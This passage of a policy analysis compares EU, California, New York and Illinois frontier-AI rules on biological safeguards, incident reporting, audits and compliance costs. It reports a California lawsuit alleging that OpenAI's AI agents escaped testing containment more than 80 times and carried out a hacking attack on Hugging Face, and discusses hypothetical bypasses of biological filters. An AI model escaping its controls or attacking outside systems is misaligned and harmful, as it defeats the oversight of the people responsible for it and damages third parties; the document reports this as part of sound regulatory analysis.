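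The EU Code of Practice is a better backup for some events because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident in its own right. That would help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it is less clear that the code would cover the biological near miss.

California eventually used older laws against OpenAI, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance provision, which deals with interference with rights that a community shares. The title page does not mention SB 53.

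Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and missed signs that its AI agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI had acknowledged the escape in August and said it was isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring.

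The suit supports the case for redundancy, but the backup was a general consumer law in the same state, not another state's AI law. The suit is a good reason to let states keep their general powers, but a weaker one for New York and Illinois to have their own AI statutes.

A state could bring a similar case against a developer that advertised biological filters and then left them switched off, arguing that the company had misled the public. But such a case might come too late to prevent harm. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and alerted OpenAI, and Bonta sued about four months later. When a biological filter fails, there may be no victim to report it until people fall ill.

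The penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are also small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, although the total depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is also asking for repayment of profits and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter more than the fines.

A ruling might also affect biological testing. Bonta criticizes OpenAI for removing protections from models during experiments, but biological capability tests depend on unprotected models. He mainly objects to poor isolation and monitoring, so a developer that isolates and monitors its tests well may face little risk from a ruling.

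SB 53 is in principle better suited to biological safeguards, because the attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking its framework without waiting for an attack. But the law has little enforcement history. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported. Neither that accusation nor Bonta's suit centres on biology, so it is uncertain how readily a state would act if a developer broke a commitment on biological safeguards.

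### States as testing grounds

CSIS describes the states as test beds for AI policy and argues that Congress should learn from their attempts instead of treating them as an obstacle. SB 1047's shutdown requirement drew so much opposition that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it. Michigan's pending bill covers developers based on how much they spend on computing, which could bring in cheap but capable models that the enacted state laws miss. If that approach worked, other states could adopt it to narrow one of the main gaps in biological protection.

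So far, however, legislators have mostly dropped ideas because of objections rather than results. No developer has operated under SB 1047's shutdown rule, and California removed the outside evaluator requirement from SB 53 before anyone could see whether it helped. The Illinois audits will be a real trial, but they are still more than a year away.

Even then, the results will be hard to interpret. If a developer runs the same model and filters in Illinois and Texas, comparing the two states will not show whether audits improved the model or its filters. Biological attacks are also so rare that a few years without one would prove little. Legislators will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often auditors find that a company violated its framework or outside testers find dangerous abilities that the developer missed.

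Other governments can learn from this evidence only if they see it. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of models they use internally, and warn that important findings could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They would rather states passed such information to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security.

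The most useful lesson so far came from an accident, the Hugging Face attack, which revealed a gap in SB 53 less than a year after Newsom signed it. Within weeks, OpenAI asked for the law to be strengthened. SB 53 already requires the state to review it every year. Congress could require the same kind of review in a single federal statute, but it would have to act on the findings, and Weinberg doubts that it would because it has never passed a general privacy law for the internet. When several legislatures regulate AI, one can make a correction even if another fails to act.

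## How far the rules differ on biological risk

Those who favor one set of rules and those who favor several both assume that the rules differ in ways that matter. The table below compares the rules in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

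| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Models | General-purpose, normally from 10²⁵ operations; AI Office can designate smaller ones | General, above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
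| Developers with the main duties | Any with such a model on the EU market | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Biological risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; no casualty figure | Expert-level help with a weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
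| Framework | Risk assessment, mitigation, and security against at least insiders and non-state attackers | Ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations and security of weights | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics |
| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators for each new model, with exceptions | Disclosure of any use | Disclosure of any use | Disclosure, plus a yearly compliance audit |
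| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act, Article 101) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

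The three states define a covered model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers help to a weapon maker only if it is "expert-level", and it excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Scientists publish a great deal about how to grow and modify viruses, so a developer could dispute whether a particular answer from its model counts.

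The EU sets no such minimum. CSIS notes that its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person.

Companies with revenue below $500 million still have some duties under the state laws if they train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a basic report at release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the laws' penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid a biological incident would not be fined under them. California might still be able to use its general consumer law, as it did against OpenAI.

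### Who checks the work

The regulator receives more information under the Code than any state agency does. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The states require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but none requires them to send officials the full results of their biological tests.

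The Code is also the only one of the four that normally requires outsiders to test the model itself. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that these evaluators should have adequate access, which may include a version of the model with minimal guardrails. A biologist could use that version to measure the model's knowledge of biology, and not only how well its filters hide it. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an existing one, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter for biology, where few people have the necessary expertise.

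The Illinois auditor checks the developer's compliance, not the model itself. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the review to take place on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

Published accounts disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act requires audits. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the act's obligations and gives a start date of July 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act includes neither third-party audits nor whistleblower protection.

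The statute supports MultiState's account. Governor Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it does not require the developer to hire outside evaluators. It has no section on whistleblowers. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

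A later bill introduced in the New York State Assembly on 29 July 2026 also suggests that the act does not require audits, because the bill would add them. Large developers would have to hire a third party each year to verify that they had followed their frameworks (New York State Assembly, 2026). From 2029 the state would have to accredit these verifiers.

### A bypass that has harmed no one

Suppose that in February 2028, when all four regimes will be fully in force, a large developer that has signed the Code discovers a way to reliably bypass the biological filters on its released model. It has no evidence that anyone has used the method, and no one has been hurt.

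The developer would not have to report the bypass in California, because it is not a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. It has caused none of the harm that three of the law's four categories require, and it does not fit the fourth, because a person could defeat the filter without any deception by the model. The same is true in New York and Illinois. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

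The developer probably has no incident to report in Europe. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Tricking a filter probably doesn't count as a cybersecurity breach, because the user hasn't broken into anything and Kodama and Chen's example of a breach is the theft of model weights, though one could argue otherwise.

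The developer does have other duties in Europe. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that the Commission expects companies to record information that could signal the lead-up to a serious incident. If the developer relied on the filters to justify the model's remaining risk to the AI Office, the bypass undermines that justification, and the developer would probably have to revise its report. The AI Office could then learn of the problem even though no incident had occurred.

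No state law would directly require the developer to publish the bypass. What it must do depends largely on what it has already written:

- If its framework promises effective filters, leaving the bypass open could violate the framework and lead to a fine.
- If it has told the public that the filters work, repeating the claim could be a misleading statement. All three states make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
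- If it makes a material change to its framework in response, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- If it releases a substantially modified model, it must publish a new transparency report.

A developer that only repaired the filter might not have to publish anything. In Illinois, the next annual audit could reveal the episode if it involved a breach of the framework, and the developer would have to publish a summary of the audit's findings.

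In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act could propose a rule on reporting near misses without new legislation. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, although developers might dispute how far that power extends. SB 53 and SB 315 give officials no similar general power.

### A user obtains serious help

Now suppose a user has used the bypass to get expert-level instructions for producing a dangerous virus. The developer has closed the account, and still no one has been hurt.

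The danger is much greater, but the legal position in the three states hardly changes. Each law covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The more natural reading is that the developer has nothing to report, because the instructions have not yet caused any harm. A regulator could argue that the risk materialised when the model gave expert-level help, but the definition also requires harm.

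A cautious developer might report the event anyway, since all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. If regulators adopted the broader reading, the developer would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, and 72 hours to tell New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the event posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

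The answer under the Code is probably also no. ALLAI notes, using the example of critical infrastructure, that a signatory must report disruption the model is "reasonably suspected" of causing. This lowers the standard of proof, but there must still be some harm that the model is suspected of causing. The developer would have an even stronger reason to revise its report to the AI Office, because someone had now exploited the weakness.

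The regimes differ more clearly once someone is hurt. If the user died after catching the virus while growing it, a signatory would have ten days to tell the AI Office. Whether state laws would require a report would remain uncertain. They define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and do not make clear whether one death from work that could have killed many people counts as that risk materialising.

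Even if the developer reported the event to a state, the public might learn little. California's yearly report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

An employee could report a danger to officials even when the company has no duty to. California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health from a catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen note that California's protection applies to employees based in the state. Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. A biological tester in New York would have to rely on other laws, which the RAISE Act leaves in place.

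### Conflict, duplication or gap

The differences fall mostly under duplication and gaps.

| Difference | Type | Consequence for biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Incident deadlines | Duplication | A report sent to every authority within 72 hours would usually be in time after a biological incident; imminent danger requires faster disclosure |
| Registration and fees in New York and Illinois only | Duplication | No direct effect |
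| More detailed framework in New York | Duplication | One detailed framework can serve all three states |
| Report to the AI Office and public summaries in the states | Mostly duplication | The same tests inform both, but the AI Office sees more |
| Outside evaluation | Gap in California and New York | Developers can choose to check their own biological tests |
| Bypasses and serious help that have not yet caused harm | Gap in all three states; the EU may fill part of it | Officials may not learn of a weakness in time |
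| Whistleblower protection | Gap in New York | Staff there have no specific protection under the RAISE Act |
| Models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations | Gap in the states | Only the EU regulates them, if developers sell them there |
| Specialised biological models | Gap in all four | No duty to assess or reduce risk |

Despite these differences, a developer can obey all four regimes at once. All three states avoid one possible conflict by letting developers redact what they publish to protect public safety, since a detailed account of a bypass would help other people repeat it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

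### Same methods, different scope

CSIS concludes that governments agree on the basic duties that rules for frontier models should impose, such as publishing a safety framework, but disagree about which companies, models, risks and harms the rules should cover.

Europe and the United States differ less on biological risk than on AI risk in general. The EU covers some risks that the US states leave out, such as large-scale manipulation, but all four regimes cover biological weapons. They differ mainly in the size of the models and the amount of harm they cover.

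The EU's threshold could capture about six times as many models as the states'. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which by May 2026 was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The three largest came from xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic or Google, which suggests that Epoch AI may have missed some models or underestimated their compute. Many newer models have also appeared since.

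The EU's wider coverage is not yet complete. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The three states govern the same models and the same risks but differ in their methods, including audits, whistleblower protection and incident deadlines. This is almost the reverse of the pattern CSIS describes. CSIS understates the difference in incident deadlines by giving Illinois a typical deadline of 15 days, when the enacted text sets 72 hours.

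The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that meeting California's rule does not satisfy New York's. The objection is legally correct. Each state's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and New York has requirements that California lacks. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and three contacts before it can offer a frontier model in New York. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

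These requirements add work but do not change what the developer must do about biological risk. The substantive duties are similar enough that one set of documents can cover most of them. All three states accept a transparency report as part of a larger document such as a system card, so one well-written card could meet the reporting requirement in all three. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

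The Center's objection also applies in reverse. A developer could meet every requirement in New York and still violate California's law by failing to tell its risk staff about their whistleblower rights.

### Equivalence clauses

All three states have equivalence clauses for federal standards, but in California and New York a federal standard can replace only the duty to report incidents.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead. If it breaks them, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

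Because a guidance document can qualify, California could make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. California would still require them to produce a safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's clause is nearly the same, except that developers must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. California and Illinois do not require copies, so their officials could lose a direct source of information if developers switched to a federal system.

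Illinois has the broadest clause, which would let a federal standard replace the whole act, including the framework and audit requirements. It also sets the strictest conditions, because the standard would have to require comparable audits and address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law. A federal law that required only publication and incident reports would not qualify.

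Developers have little chance to use these clauses yet because Congress has passed no comparable law. None of the three states accepts compliance with another state's law or the EU Code in place of compliance with its own. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours must still report it to California, even though both states define an incident the same way. SB 3444, the failed Illinois liability bill, would have accepted compliance with the EU's requirements.

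Equivalence clauses could also help get near misses reported. A federal rule that required developers to report serious bypasses would be stricter than the state rules, so states could designate it as an alternative to their own. But if the federal rule were voluntary, a developer would have little reason to choose it over a state rule that did not require such reports.

### Specialised biological models

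Some AI models work mainly with DNA or protein sequences. Researchers use them to predict how a protein will behave or to design a new one, and a skilled person might be able to use the same abilities to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

These models may fall outside all four regimes. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The state laws cover foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designs proteins would probably fail these tests, however much computing power its developer used.

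Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not be enough to cover specialised models. The AI Office's power to designate smaller models is unlikely to help either, because the duties apply only to general-purpose models.

The exclusion depends on the model, not the company. A large developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, so a company could have to meet all the state duties for its chatbot but none for its protein model. A university or start-up that built only the protein model would have no state duties to meet.

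Some uses of specialised models may still come under the rules because a general model is involved. For example, an AI agent could run a protein design program, interpret the results and suggest what to try next. The state laws exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. The agent's developer would therefore have to consider such help in its risk assessment, while the developer of the design program would not.

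A company might also build a biological model by retraining a large general one. The state laws count the computing power used in the original training as well as in later changes, so the total could exceed 10²⁶ operations. The model would still have to be general enough to count as a foundation model. If it was, and the company's revenue was below $500 million, the company would have only the basic duties and face no fine for breaking them.

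California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This requirement does not cover the definition of "foundation model", which keeps specialised biological models outside the law.

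## Whether compliance work takes staff away from safeguards

OpenAI has warned that a patchwork of laws uses up resources better spent on safety, which is partly a claim about how skilled people spend their time. The warning applies to biological safeguards only if the people who do the compliance work also test models for biological risk or tune the filters, the extra work does not itself improve the safeguards, and the developer fails to hire enough staff to cover it. Otherwise, overlapping rules may cost a developer money without weakening its protection against biological misuse.

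No one appears to have published a measurement of how much staff time compliance work takes from a biological safety team. Measuring this would require time records from before and after a law took effect, and a developer would have to release them. Those who claim that diversion happens don't offer figures either. In *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation writes that duplicate filings move capital "away from actual safety research and toward administrative management". Kirkwood makes a similar claim in CyberScoop, but concedes that large enterprises "can usually keep up" because they have dedicated legal and compliance teams. That is a large concession, since most duties in the state laws fall only on large developers.

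Anthropic seems to divide compliance and safeguards work. Its Transparency Hub describes a compliance team that obtains certifications and a separate Safeguards team that tests its policies with outside experts, but doesn't give the size of either team. Even with separate teams, compliance work could still take up safeguards staff's time, since some compliance questions need the people who ran the tests.

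### Estimates of the hours

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports answers of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. These are guesses by chatbots, and they concern a June 2025 version of the bill that, by Rinehart's account, still required regular outside audits, which the law taking effect in January 2027 does not require.

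Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a federal rule that would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that the rule would cover up to 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculates that this comes to 333 hours per company. If the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

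Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that its total was much too low. They had an interest in saying so, but official estimates of paperwork are often poor. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The review found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

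The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 is less helpful on this question. It lists unknown but potentially significant costs to state bodies, such as the Labor Commissioner, who would enforce the whistleblower rules. These costs don't show whether compliance would take a developer's biologists away from safeguards.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft that the European Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the estimate was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the total investment. For a model a hundredth of that size, the share was 1.34%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the draft predates the Code of Practice. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules than those then under negotiation.

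Even if compliance costs are a small share of investment, compliance could still take staff away from safeguards, because expert time may be scarcer than money. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations of each model would need three extra operations and legal officers and two extra professional testers or research scientists. For the largest models, they would work for a little over five months. The two testers or scientists would together spend about 1,600 hours on each of these models, across all risks and not only biology. But they would spend that time testing the model, which is safety work.

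### What developers were already doing

Some observers think the laws add little work. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says the companies that SB 53 covers are "basically already doing these things". Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, and state senator Andrew Gounardes made the same argument for that bill in August 2025. They cited the AI companies that had agreed to follow the EU Code as evidence that developers could manage New York's rules (Gounardes (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*).

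Bores and Gounardes were promoting their own bill, and even a feasible duty can take up a biologist's week. Ji had less at stake. If she is right, SB 53 diverts few people at companies that already did the work, but it also adds little to their safeguards. Those companies would still have to put their existing practices into the form the law requires.

Anthropic has shown how a developer can do that job once for several governments. In December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers how Anthropic tests models for biological and other catastrophic risks, what it does when a model reaches a given tier, and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote that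 much of the framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years, and that it would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which the company did not name.

By July 2026, Anthropic's description of its framework also listed harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU Code covers but the state laws do not. This suggests that Anthropic extended the document to suit European rules rather than writing a second one. If so, its staff could describe their biological tests once and use that description in every jurisdiction.

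A shared framework doesn't remove all the repeated work. Developers must still send incident reports to separate offices and write the more detailed model report that the EU requires. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls some of New York's provisions "a marked departure", so someone has to check the shared text against each law. Anthropic also keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that overlaps with the shared framework.

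Other developers could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written as if by an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with either. The Commission has also promised a "reduced administrative burden" to developers that sign the Code, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta did not sign, so it may spend more time showing that it complies.

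### Required work that improves safeguards

Time recorded as compliance work can also be time spent on safeguards. Suppose a developer is about to release an updated model. Its biologists want two weeks to repeat their virology tests, but the product team thinks the model has barely changed and wants to release it now. The biologists are more likely to get their two weeks if the company's framework promises biological tests for every new model and a state can fine the company for breaking that promise. Those two weeks would be recorded as compliance, but the tests may show that the model needs a stricter filter.

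The EU Code requires much work of this kind. In extracts published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories commit to safety mitigations throughout a model's life. In a separate set (Future of Life Institute, 2025), they commit to basing release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable and to assigning responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. Building a filter to meet these commitments is safeguard work. Describing the filter to the AI Office is closer to paperwork, although having to justify the filter may help a biologist find its flaws.

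SB 53 requires less new work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law, unlike SB 1047, does not require developers to disclose details of their testing. The law's main benefit may be to protect existing tests, because, as Anthropic argues, developers can no longer quietly abandon their commitments. Safety teams compete with other teams for staff and computing time, and a legal duty strengthens their claim to both.

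This benefit shrinks as similar laws accumulate. A second law that requires the same test result on a different form adds only paperwork, unless it also requires a new kind of check, such as the Illinois audits. The complaint that compliance work takes staff away from safeguards is therefore more persuasive against a third nearly identical filing than against regulation in general.

### The evidence from cybersecurity

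Cybersecurity staff have dealt with overlapping rules for much longer, and several organisations have tried to measure the burden. The best study is GAO's *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020), which members of Congress requested and the federal government funded. It examined the security rules that four federal agencies impose on states in return for access to tax, health, criminal justice and social security data. Between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements set a value that differed from another agency's. For example, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services required states to keep audit records for ten years, while the FBI required only one year. GAO calls such differences conflicts, though a state could satisfy both agencies by keeping records for ten years.

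In early 2019 GAO surveyed the chief information security officers of the states, the territories and the District of Columbia, and 50 of the 55 replied. Of the 46 who answered a question about the effects of these differences, 37 reported a moderate to very great increase in staff hours. Thirty-three said the differences had made it at least moderately harder to meet their state's missions, which is the closest the survey came to measuring whether staff were diverted from other work. One official wrote that dealing with the differences left less time for the main job of securing data.

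States gave 164 estimates of the average time they spent on one agency's assessment, and 97 were above 300 staff hours. Twenty-four states estimated that at least 188 assessments over three years cost a total of $43.8 million to $67 million, or roughly $233,000 to $356,000 each.

But the same officials mostly thought the assessments worked, despite the burden. Among those who gave a rating, 74% to 81%, depending on the agency, called them at least moderately effective.

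GAO did not test whether the extra work made state systems less secure. It wrote in its summary only that the differing requirements "could ultimately detract from security efforts". The respondents were also not neutral, since the association of state chief information officers said that harmonising these rules was its top lobbying priority (NASCIO, 2020).

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses from industry and others. Many respondents said that spending on compliance had drawn resources away from security programmes. A council representing the financial sector said that many security chiefs spent between 30% and more than 50% of their time on compliance. The government paid for the consultation, but the evidence came from whoever chose to write in, including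 many trade associations whose members would save money under simpler rules. The office says the summaries do not represent its own views.

In *Testimony of Pat Warren*, Warren (2024) of the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' lobby group, told a House subcommittee about a survey of large financial institutions but did not say how many took part. "Several firms" reported that their cybersecurity teams spent more than 70% of their time on compliance. Some banks had postponed new projects, or preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they had dealt with examination findings. Others kept to their schedules, but their staff worked very long hours and some of them left.

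Of the evidence in these sources, the postponed projects come closest to showing diversion directly. But the weakness an examiner finds may be real, and a bank may be right to fix it before starting something new. The 70% figure also covers all compliance, including work that a single regulator would require. The surveyed firms said 25% of the requests they received during examinations duplicated or resembled others, which better indicates how much of the burden comes from having several regulators.

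These conditions apply to AI developers to different degrees. Warren says that the same technical staff often answer several regulators, and this is probably true of biological safety teams too, since few people understand both virology and language models. Compliance is much less likely to take as much work as it does in banking. Large banks have examiners on site and can produce thousands of pages for a single examination. The state AI laws impose nothing so intrusive, and even Illinois will require only one audit a year. Hiring also differs, because a state security office depends on a public budget, whereas the largest AI developers can pay for more staff if they can find them. Because there are so few frontier developers, how one company organises its staff could also matter more than any average from another industry.

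### A staff-hours calculation

A rough calculation can show when diversion would be large enough to matter. It assumes the worst on all three conditions: the biological safety team does the work itself, the work does nothing for safeguards, and the developer hires nobody. The other assumptions are:

- Four regimes apply: the EU, California, New York and Illinois.
- Each takes 500 hours a year of the biological team's time. This is above the Commerce Department's 333 hours and within Rinehart's range for later years, but those figures covered all staff and all risks, so it is probably too high.
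- One person works 1,800 hours a year.
- A large team has 40 people and a small team has five. Both sizes are invented.
- With a shared filing, the first regime takes 500 hours and each of the others takes 50 hours of adaptation.

The middle row of the table uses a less optimistic assumption from banking, where Warren's survey found that firms could reuse only 30% of their examination documents. At that rate, each additional regime takes 350 hours.

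| Method | Hours a year | Share of large team's time | Share of small team's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filings | 2,000 | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| Filings with 30% reuse | 1,550 | 2.2% | 17.2% |
| Shared filing | 650 | 0.9% | 7.2% |

Team size affects the loss more than shared filing does. A team of five loses eight times as large a share of its time as a team of 40, while a shared filing cuts the loss to about a third. A small team with a shared filing therefore still loses a larger share of its time than a large team that files separately. Losing a fifth of a small team's time could well delay a new filter or a round of tests, while a large team would barely notice a 3% loss.

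Sharing documents can also save more time than reducing the number of laws. If Congress replaced the three state laws with one federal law, a developer that prepared separate filings for the federal government and the EU would spend 1,000 hours. With a shared filing, it would spend 650 hours complying with all four existing regimes.

The 500-hour figure is the weakest assumption. If lawyers and compliance officers did nine-tenths of the work, separate filings would take 2.2% of the small team's time instead of 22.2%. But some duties apply to each new model rather than each year. A developer that released four models a year and spent 500 hours per regime on each would need 8,000 hours a year, nearly all of the small team's time.

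A sensible company would hire more staff rather than let compliance work take them away from safeguards. The 2,000 hours in the first row equal the work of 1.1 full-time specialists. The Future Society assumed a salary of about €425,000 for its most expensive testers, and at that salary the hours would cost about €470,000 a year. That is around 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which most state duties begin.

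Any developer subject to the main state duties could therefore afford to hire someone to make up the lost time, but might not find the right person quickly. Hiring a specialist from another developer or a public health laboratory also leaves that employer without one of its specialists. Compliance work taking staff away from safeguards is most plausible at a rich company with a small biological team, in the first months after a new duty begins. The RAISE Act and the Illinois audits each came with a year or more of notice, which gives developers some time to recruit.

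## Whether developers build to the strictest rule or move to the weakest

A developer can operate where the rules are weak, avoiding much compliance work along with any protection it brings. It can also apply the strictest rule it faces to every customer, sell different versions in different markets, or release later where the rules are strict. Whether fragmentation strengthens biological safeguards depends heavily on which of these options developers choose.

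### Conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies follow a European rule worldwide because separate versions would cost more. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* she gives five conditions for it:

- The jurisdiction has a market that companies do not want to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules.
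- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules cover something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. Capital, by contrast, can leave.
- Companies would find it costly to split the product into separate versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the draft EU AI Act. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change their products abroad, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. They expected a de facto effect for some general-purpose models, especially if developers had to change a model early in its training to comply.

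Their reasoning rests on a comparison of profits outside the EU. A company that has already made a compliant version for Europe will sell it elsewhere too if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and V₁ is the part of that version's compliance cost that grows with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding amounts for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of making that second version lawful in other countries, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

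A biological filter lowers R₁ if it blocks legitimate researchers who then cancel their subscriptions, and it raises V₁ because it uses computing power on every request. Both are reasons to sell a version without the filter outside Europe, unless a second version would be expensive to maintain.

### How far the conditions hold

The European market is large enough for EU AI rules to spread abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, using estimates from 2021 and 2022 that ranged up to 22%. They added that a rule spreads only if companies sell across borders. EU rules on chemicals spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, while rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell within one region. Frontier AI is more like chemicals because a few companies sell the same models almost everywhere.

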